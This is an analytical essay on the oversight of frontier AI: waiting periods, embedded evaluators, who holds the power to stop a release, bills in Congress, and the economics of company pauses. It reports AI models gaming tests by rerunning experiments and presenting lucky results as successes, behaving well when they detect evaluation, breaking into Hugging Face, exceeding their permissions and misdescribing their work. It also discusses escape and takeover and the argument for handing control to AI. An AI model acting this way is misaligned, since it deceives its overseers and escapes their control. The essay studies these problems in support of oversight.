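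Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and that its chance of coming to light is the same on each day of checking. If finding it takes *τ* days on average, the chance that people find it within a wait of *W* days is

$$1 - e^{-W/\tau}$$

If a flaw takes 60 days to find on average, roughly what OpenAI's engineers needed, a 14-day wait gives a 21% chance of finding it. The chance rises to 63% with a 60-day wait and 78% with a 90-day wait. Real flaws are less regular than this. Some show up on the first afternoon of testing, and others may stay hidden throughout testing if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test.

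People can also use the time for work that doesn't depend on understanding the model, such as improving security. During a six-week training delay, for example, Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security makes it harder for anyone to steal a model and harder for the model to escape.

But a waiting period by itself is not a refusal point, because it can end without anyone deciding whether to proceed. Under the 14-day rule as Amodei words it, the model becomes available for capability research on day 15 unless someone intervenes, just as a stock exchange reopens after a 15-minute halt. Anthropic's managers could still hold a model back, and the company has already delayed the full internal deployment of one, but the rule has no criteria for when they must.

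Fable 5's behaviour in Epoch AI's test shows why a waiting period needs a criterion. Suppose evaluators discovered on the tenth day of a wait that a new model reruns its experiments until it gets a lucky result, then presents that result as a success. A rule with a criterion could bar any model from capability research until it reports such results honestly in nearly all of a set of planted cases. Without a criterion, the evaluators can only report what they found, and a manager with a competitor a few months behind has to decide whether to act on it.

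A developer can train a model to pass a fixed test, and a test written today may miss the dangers of a model two generations from now. So the criterion should probably include a judgement by named people as well as a score. The agency in Amodei's proposal could make that judgement, since its power to extend the wait would be a form of refusal authority. This would work much better if the model stayed on hold until the agency decided. If the wait could expire without a decision, an understaffed agency might let a model through without reviewing it.

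### Handing the decisions to AI

A model that completes its waiting period may be better at AI research than the people who approve it. Some people in the field conclude that humans must eventually hand over the important decisions to more capable AI. Their critics call this view "handoverism".

The case for deliberately handing control to AI starts from the experiments in which adding a person to a better AI usually made the results worse. On this view, if AI becomes better at nearly everything, a human veto will mostly block good decisions, and companies or states that keep one will fall behind those that drop it. Control would then pass to AI anyway, so people would do better to hand it to systems they have reason to trust than to lose it by accident. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" has argued that a handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations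 keep giving more of themselves to the technology.

Amodei calls turning government over to AI "a terrible idea", though some rivals associate his company with it. He says that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, but that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination to get them, and he thinks the same is true of rule by AI. He does not object to AI that drives a car or designs a drug on its own, but he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. OpenAI also says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

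Another reply doesn't depend on valuing democracy. The argument for a handover assumes that the AI's aims match people's, which nobody can yet verify. A government that keeps its veto can follow an AI's advice 999 times out of 1,000, get most of the benefit, and still stop if it finds that the AI's aims are slightly wrong. If it gives up the veto, it may have no way to get it back, so the case for refusing irreversible steps when in doubt applies to the handover itself.

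A weakness of that reply is that a veto is worth little to someone who can't follow what they are vetoing. If a president or board approves whatever the AI recommends because nobody there can evaluate it, the oversight is only formal. Mowshowitz raises this objection against nearly everyone who rejects a handover. He thinks most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI.

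As a partial answer, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using trusted AI systems to monitor others, so that the trusted ones stay ahead and the rest never become powerful enough to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of their research AI already does.

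Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, argued in lectures in November 2026 that an AI takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, while people still understand enough to build the security and institutions needed to stop later.

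## Outside evaluators inside AI companies, and who can stop a release

A safety check on a new AI model does little good if only the company that wants to release it can act on the result. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside their companies. These evaluators cannot stop a release, though they can see much more than earlier testers, who often examined only the finished model shortly before it was released.

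### Who is inside, and on what terms

In October Anthropic gave six people from METR office space, company computers and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand cuts only in categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, exchanges with lawyers and the design of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that if METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what they were. Other evaluators have less freedom. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

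Evaluators with a right to publish may still be unable to show readers the important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November study of the company's research speed, though METR could at least report that evidence had been removed.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay by a team of six. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

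| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect bad behaviour |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; others only after telling OpenAI | Pre-approved researchers |
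| What the company can keep out of reports | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

The other two assessors at OpenAI are METR and Goodfire. METR will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

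Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also bar Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen. The restrictions are a serious weakness because a worried message between two engineers may be the first sign that a manager is rushing a decision.

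Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. The committee will also get Transluce's full, unredacted findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That is a power to refuse, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and the evaluators can only ask it to use that power.

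The blogger Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. METR's ties have not stopped it from criticising Anthropic in public since September. The point about revocation still stands, because a company can dismiss the evaluators it invites in.

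The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September has the same weakness, because a company that hires its own auditor can usually replace it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

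Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that no leading AI company has yet described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. They define control as the ability of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt an action in time to change the outcome. Those people and institutions must also answer for failing to use this ability. Today, an embedded evaluator who notices a danger and keeps quiet risks little beyond their reputation.

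Their first proposal is to name the person responsible for each important decision, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible, but objectors' names would stay confidential so that a junior engineer could say no without suffering for it.

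Naming people can also make them defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They therefore want reviewers to judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, not whether the decision turned out well.

The second proposal is to place a supervisory team inside each company, with the same access as employees and the power to stop work. A pooled fund would pay the team, so that no company could punish its own supervisor by cutting the budget. The team could halt training runs above a stated size, releases above a stated level of capability, and agents operating outside a sandbox. Whoever held this power would not report to the chief executive. A company could grant the power by contract without waiting for a law, but Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company ordered to halt years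 of work might withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad.

Third, the paper proposes publishing how long each model takes to build and to check. The supervisor would record both times, an independent team would do the checking, and an outside body would define a complete check in advance. The paper does not set a safe ratio between the two times. It focuses more on "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on its next model before anyone has settled serious questions about the last one.

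Anthropic's recent pace shows how quickly such a backlog could grow. If one team checked the three internal models from July to October 2026 one after another, and each check took 11 weeks, as METR's study of the company did, the team would finish the third about seven and a half months after the first was ready. Hiring three teams would help, if enough qualified people exist.

The evidence for these proposals is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older ways of letting somebody say no, from football referees to quarantine, and call them "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way. For now, the group asks companies only to publish who holds which power, what their two times are, and whether anyone has ever used or tested a stop, and would accept "we have not yet stopped anything" as an answer.

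### Bank supervision and Credit Suisse

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison leaves out the most important parts. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning and then to an order, and the bank knows what comes next. If necessary, the supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend or revoke the bank's licence.

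These powers did not prevent the collapse of Credit Suisse over a weekend in March 2023. The Swiss regulator FINMA had raised concerns about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest. After the collapse, FINMA said its powers needed strengthening.

One plausible explanation is that closing a large bank can start the panic its supervisor fears, so there is never a good time to do it. Blocking an AI release is much less drastic, because the developer can keep selling its existing models. An AI supervisor might therefore use this power more readily than FINMA could use its own. But once hospitals and power companies depend on a model, ordering its withdrawal could be as hard as closing a bank.

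Bank examiners can also draw on centuries of bank failures and on agreed measures of how much loss a bank can absorb. Evaluators of frontier AI have a harder job in this respect, because they have to look for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.

Banking offers some support for starting with a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. The clearing house inspected members when rumours spread about them, and could suspend or expel any that failed. The banks had a strong reason to accept this, because a panic at one could spread to the others. AI companies have a similar but weaker reason, because an accident at one can bring regulation on all of them.

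### Two months between a sign and its meaning

OpenAI's engineers took from May to July 2026 to understand the early signs of the incident that affected Hugging Face, even though nobody was withholding information from them. An outside supervisor with the power to stop the tests in May would have had to stop them before anyone could explain why it was necessary.

Transluce's six-week pilot is shorter than that delay. The outsiders who investigated the incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

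Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. This supports bringing evaluators in early, but OpenAI's engineers were there early too, and it still took them two months. A supervisor therefore needs permission to pause the work over an unexplained warning sign, without first proving that it is dangerous.

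### When evaluators cannot tell

Some critics doubt that evaluators could judge a model's safety even with unlimited access. Apollo names evaluation awareness as one of the main limits of testing finished models. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Suppose evaluators start with a probability *p* that a model is dangerous. Their test catches a dangerous model with probability *d*, unless the model recognises the test, which happens with probability *r*, and then it always passes. Safe models always pass too. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous is

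$$\frac{p\,[1 - d(1-r)]}{p\,[1 - d(1-r)] + (1 - p)}$$

With *p* at 10% and *d* at 90%, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 1% if dangerous models never recognise the test, but only to about 8% if they recognise it 80% of the time. If releasing a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the company should hold back any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. A pass would therefore justify a release only in the first case, and evaluators may not know which case they are in.

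Embedded evaluators can look for evidence outside the tests. Apollo will examine whether models tried to escape control while OpenAI's staff used them for ordinary work. Transluce will read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Both methods should make it harder for a model to pass by behaving well only when it suspects a test, although a model might also suspect that someone reads its reasoning.

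It would help to know how often outside tests have changed a company's plans. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, but there seems to be no public account of what the institute found or how OpenAI responded. The institute may have found nothing serious, or OpenAI may have quietly fixed what it found, so the test offers no public evidence that outsiders can influence a release.

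Whether an evaluator's "cannot tell" should count as a refusal depends partly on who is responsible for the doubt. If a release can go ahead when evaluators are unsure, a company can benefit from withholding information, because evaluators who see less will be unsure more often. Holding the release instead gives the company a reason to share that information.

Nobody can prove that a model is completely safe, so a rule that treated every doubt as a refusal would prevent any release. It would also let a timid evaluator block a model without giving a reason. Evaluators should therefore have to say what they cannot determine and what evidence would settle it. If the company has that evidence, the release can wait until the company hands it over.

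If no available evidence would settle the question, the decision should depend on whether the company can reverse the step. Limited access through an API may be acceptable, because the company can withdraw it. Serious doubt about publishing the weights should count as a refusal. Rosenbacke and colleagues would allow a company to accept a defined uncertainty explicitly, with a named person answerable for the decision. That is a reasonable rule for reversible steps, but making someone answerable would not let the company recall published weights.

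### Three bills in Congress

A law could give someone outside the company the power to stop a release, and the company could not revoke that power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American proposals, none of which has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, allow the government to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

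| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
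| If officials do not act | Release apparently goes ahead | Release waits | Release apparently goes ahead if the model meets the standards |

The last row matters most when evaluators cannot tell whether a model is safe. Under MONITOR, the developer needs approval, so officials can hold a model back by not approving it. Under the other two, officials would apparently have to decide that a model was dangerous enough to block.

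Stopping a release could be difficult if the law sets a high bar. The July version of FRONTIER let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Jacobs describes SAFE AI's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A hidden flaw that might do harm two models later would probably not meet either standard.

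SAFE AI has the advantage of covering models before a company uses them internally. A rule that applies only at release would have come too late for the 2026 incident, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The separate AI Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, would also miss such cases. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

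SAFE AI would also let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They will still be short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds of both houses needed to override a presidential veto. SAFE AI is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and it is still a discussion draft. Some support comes from the industry. Amodei's November outline includes government authority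 to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Capture and abuse of the stop

Opponents of letting the government stop a release can argue that this only moves the problem to officials, who may come to share the views of the companies they supervise or use the power to reward friends and punish enemies.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a warning about the first danger. The American regulator let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Something similar could happen with AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to supervise their developers have worked for one of those developers or hope to.

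Recent American policy gives some reason to worry about the second. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), the Trump administration was dictating by July 2026 which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. The government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

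The White House has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to British testers until the US government has tested them. Anthropic did not provide its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK institute. American officials say they want to secure US systems first, which is a plausible reason. But the request shows that a government with power over access to a model can reduce the number of independent checks on it.

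Supporters of a stop can reply that the company already holds this power, and that it usually has more to gain from a release than any official does. Like the power to extend a waiting period, a stop also cannot force anyone to release a dangerous model. But it can do a lot of damage to one business. If officials hold one company's model for three months while a rival sells a similar one, lifting the hold will not bring back the lost customers.

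Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest rules against such abuse. An emergency stop would be short, and only an independent body could extend it. Companies would have the right to a fast appeal. Supervisors would have to declare their interests and wait before taking a job at a company they had supervised.

Appeals work better against abuse than against capture. A company will challenge a refusal it considers unfair, but it has no reason to challenge an approval it should not have received. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore also want supervisors to record their decisions not to act, so that someone else can review them. The Credit Suisse case shows why these decisions need to be recorded and reviewed.

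Congress could also divide the power between two bodies. Suppose each approves 20% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can stop a release, only 4% of dangerous models get through, but 19% of safe ones are blocked. If both must agree to stop it, 36% of dangerous models get through and only 1% of safe ones are blocked. The first arrangement is better for irreversible releases, because an appeal can correct a wrongful block.

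The benefit of having two bodies shrinks if both tend to make the same mistakes, as with two people checking a face match. Shared mistakes are likely if the bodies answer to the same president or recruit from the same few companies. A state regulator could be a more independent check, and all three bills would leave room for one by preserving stronger state laws.

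## Company pauses: what it costs to wait when rivals do not

While Congress considers who should be able to stop a release, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to hold a model back. People who raise the competition objection predict that a company that waits will lose ground and change nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI tested that prediction at least four times in 2026.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

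Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position using the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model in game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to wait for safety work or race ahead. In each cell below, the first number is the result's value to A and the second is its value to B.

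| Prisoner's dilemma | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing leaves A better off whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B waits, 1 instead of 0 if B races), and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had waited.

In an assurance game, winning alone is worth less than waiting together.

| Assurance game | B waits | B races |
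|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best to wait if B waits and to race if B races. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is better when 4*q* > 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 50%. Two developers who would both prefer to wait may still race because neither is confident enough that the other will wait.

Which game the companies are in depends largely on how dangerous racing is to the winner. Let *W* be the value of winning alone, *d* the chance that a rushed model causes a disaster that ruins the winner too, and *S* the value of waiting together. A developer is tempted to race against a rival who waits only if

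$$(1 - d)W > S$$

With *W* at 10 and *S* at 6, the temptation disappears once *d* passes 40%. Two chief executives who agree about the prize can therefore disagree about whether cooperation is possible, because one of them thinks the technology is safer. A lead that rivals erase in four months is also easier to give up than one that lasts, because it is worth less.

A company's actions are better evidence of which game it is in than its statements, because a company in either game would like its rivals to stop. No company would wait alone in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so one that does must either see the payoffs differently or expect the wait to benefit it directly, for instance by preventing a break-in that would drive customers away.

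### A race with more than two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between *n* teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* ("enmity") measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

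If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If the leader chose more safety than that, the runner-up would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1.

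| Number of teams | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except in some cases where teams know only their own capability and don't much mind losing. More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities also makes the race more dangerous on average. A leader that sees it is far ahead can take more precautions, but one that sees a rival close behind takes fewer, and the second effect is larger.

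The percentages mean little for real companies because the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety always slows a team down and teams cannot make agreements or respond to each other's last move. The result about information is still a useful warning for anyone designing a pause. News that a rival has stopped should slow the race, but companies may speed up if they learn exactly how close the rival is.

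### What the companies had promised

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote the competition objection into its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That limits the damage from one adjustment, but two companies with such a clause could still weaken their safeguards in small steps, each responding to the other. There seems to be no public case of OpenAI using the clause.

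In 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

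Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up its promise in anticipation of this situation, which the policy concedes "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic's policy still commits it to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that reach the policy's threshold for speeding up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor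 with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Neither commitment covers the case that worries people most, in which several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. The commitment for a company in the lead may also rarely apply, since American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with honesty for openly withdrawing a commitment rather than silently breaking it. But a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's next promise now knows that the last one lasted about two and a half years, which lowers *q* in the assurance game.

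### Four decisions to wait

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. The company had said the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In October, Amodei wrote that the hold had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post otherwise scathing about Anthropic, quotes the remark.

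This is the best evidence that a company loses ground by waiting, although it comes from the company that wants credit for waiting. Rivals were also close behind. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that US officials delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer because its capabilities resembled those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's later models. So Anthropic could not have kept such abilities out of the world for long. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a programme called Project Glasswing, so people could start repairing them before similar models became widely available.

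In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August. It had already stopped some research in which models could run code or reach the internet, and restarted each project only after a review. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that progress was now extremely rapid and that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety.

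*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Its new model, Astra, might have reached a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development until it had better controls. OpenAI kept that pledge only in part. Its largest training run stayed on hold, and it said a significant number of other workloads remained paused, but some Astra training continued under stricter security.

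OpenAI has given no figure for what it lost by pausing. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The pause may have delayed that launch, but not by enough for outsiders to notice.

It also produced a better rule. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software must now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must stop the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In May, such uncertainty did not lead to a stop. However, the hour starts only when the software detects something.

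On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Infostart's *Leállították az új AI bevezetését, ijesztő dolgok derültek ki* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model had fallen short at staying within its permissions and at telling users what work it had done. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had launched two other models the week before and said more were coming soon. OpenAI lost the sales of one product but kept selling the rest. Customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes the result, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as a safety reason.

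On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the delay of at least six weeks is for work on security and alignment and did not follow any particular incident. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to that work while smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some finished models until it can detect misuse better. Amodei called these delays costly but gave no amount, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

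If the six-week delay cut six weeks from a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers, Anthropic would lose between 12% and 23% of that lead. Its shares, listed 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay. The blog also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. It still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

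The four cases give the competition objection only modest support. Anthropic lost part of a lead by waiting in the spring, and perhaps again in the winter. But neither company has shown that a pause put it permanently behind, and Anthropic later raised $81 billion in the largest share listing on record. A defender of the objection can fairly reply that the companies chose pauses they could make without serious harm. Nobody has tested a year-long wait, and these cases provide little evidence of how much a company would lose by one.

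### The Pentagon's penalty

A customer can punish a company for refusing a request faster than a rival can take advantage of the refusal. Anthropic's rules barred the use of its model Claude for domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026, the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of that week to relax those rules, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* explains that if Anthropic refused, it could lose its Pentagon contracts or be labelled a "supply chain risk", which might shut it out of defence programmes.

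Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic went to court, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. This case fits the competition objection better than any of the four pauses does, because the company that refused was penalised and a rival took the business. The refusal may still have affected the outcome, since OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. It also did not do serious damage to Anthropic, whose value rose from about $380 billion that month to about $1.3 trillion by the end of November. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have survived the same decision.

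Anthropic weakened its safety policy on when to pause development, but it kept the restrictions on use that the Pentagon wanted it to drop. These were separate issues, though Anthropic published the new policy on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum and some reports treat the two as one retreat.

### Calls to slow down together

In 2023, before these disputes, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

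In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and the agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that none of these arrangements existed.

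On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

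Amodei (2026) went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan includes agreed limits on the rate of progress, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first part, which is to admit outside evaluators.

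On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places, its perplexity is

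$$\left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better one scores lower.

Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a developer at the limit could keep using it to improve its model. Perplexity would be largely under each developer's control, unlike the share index that triggers a trading halt. Published scores would also show every company how close its rivals are,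 which is another worry under the race model.

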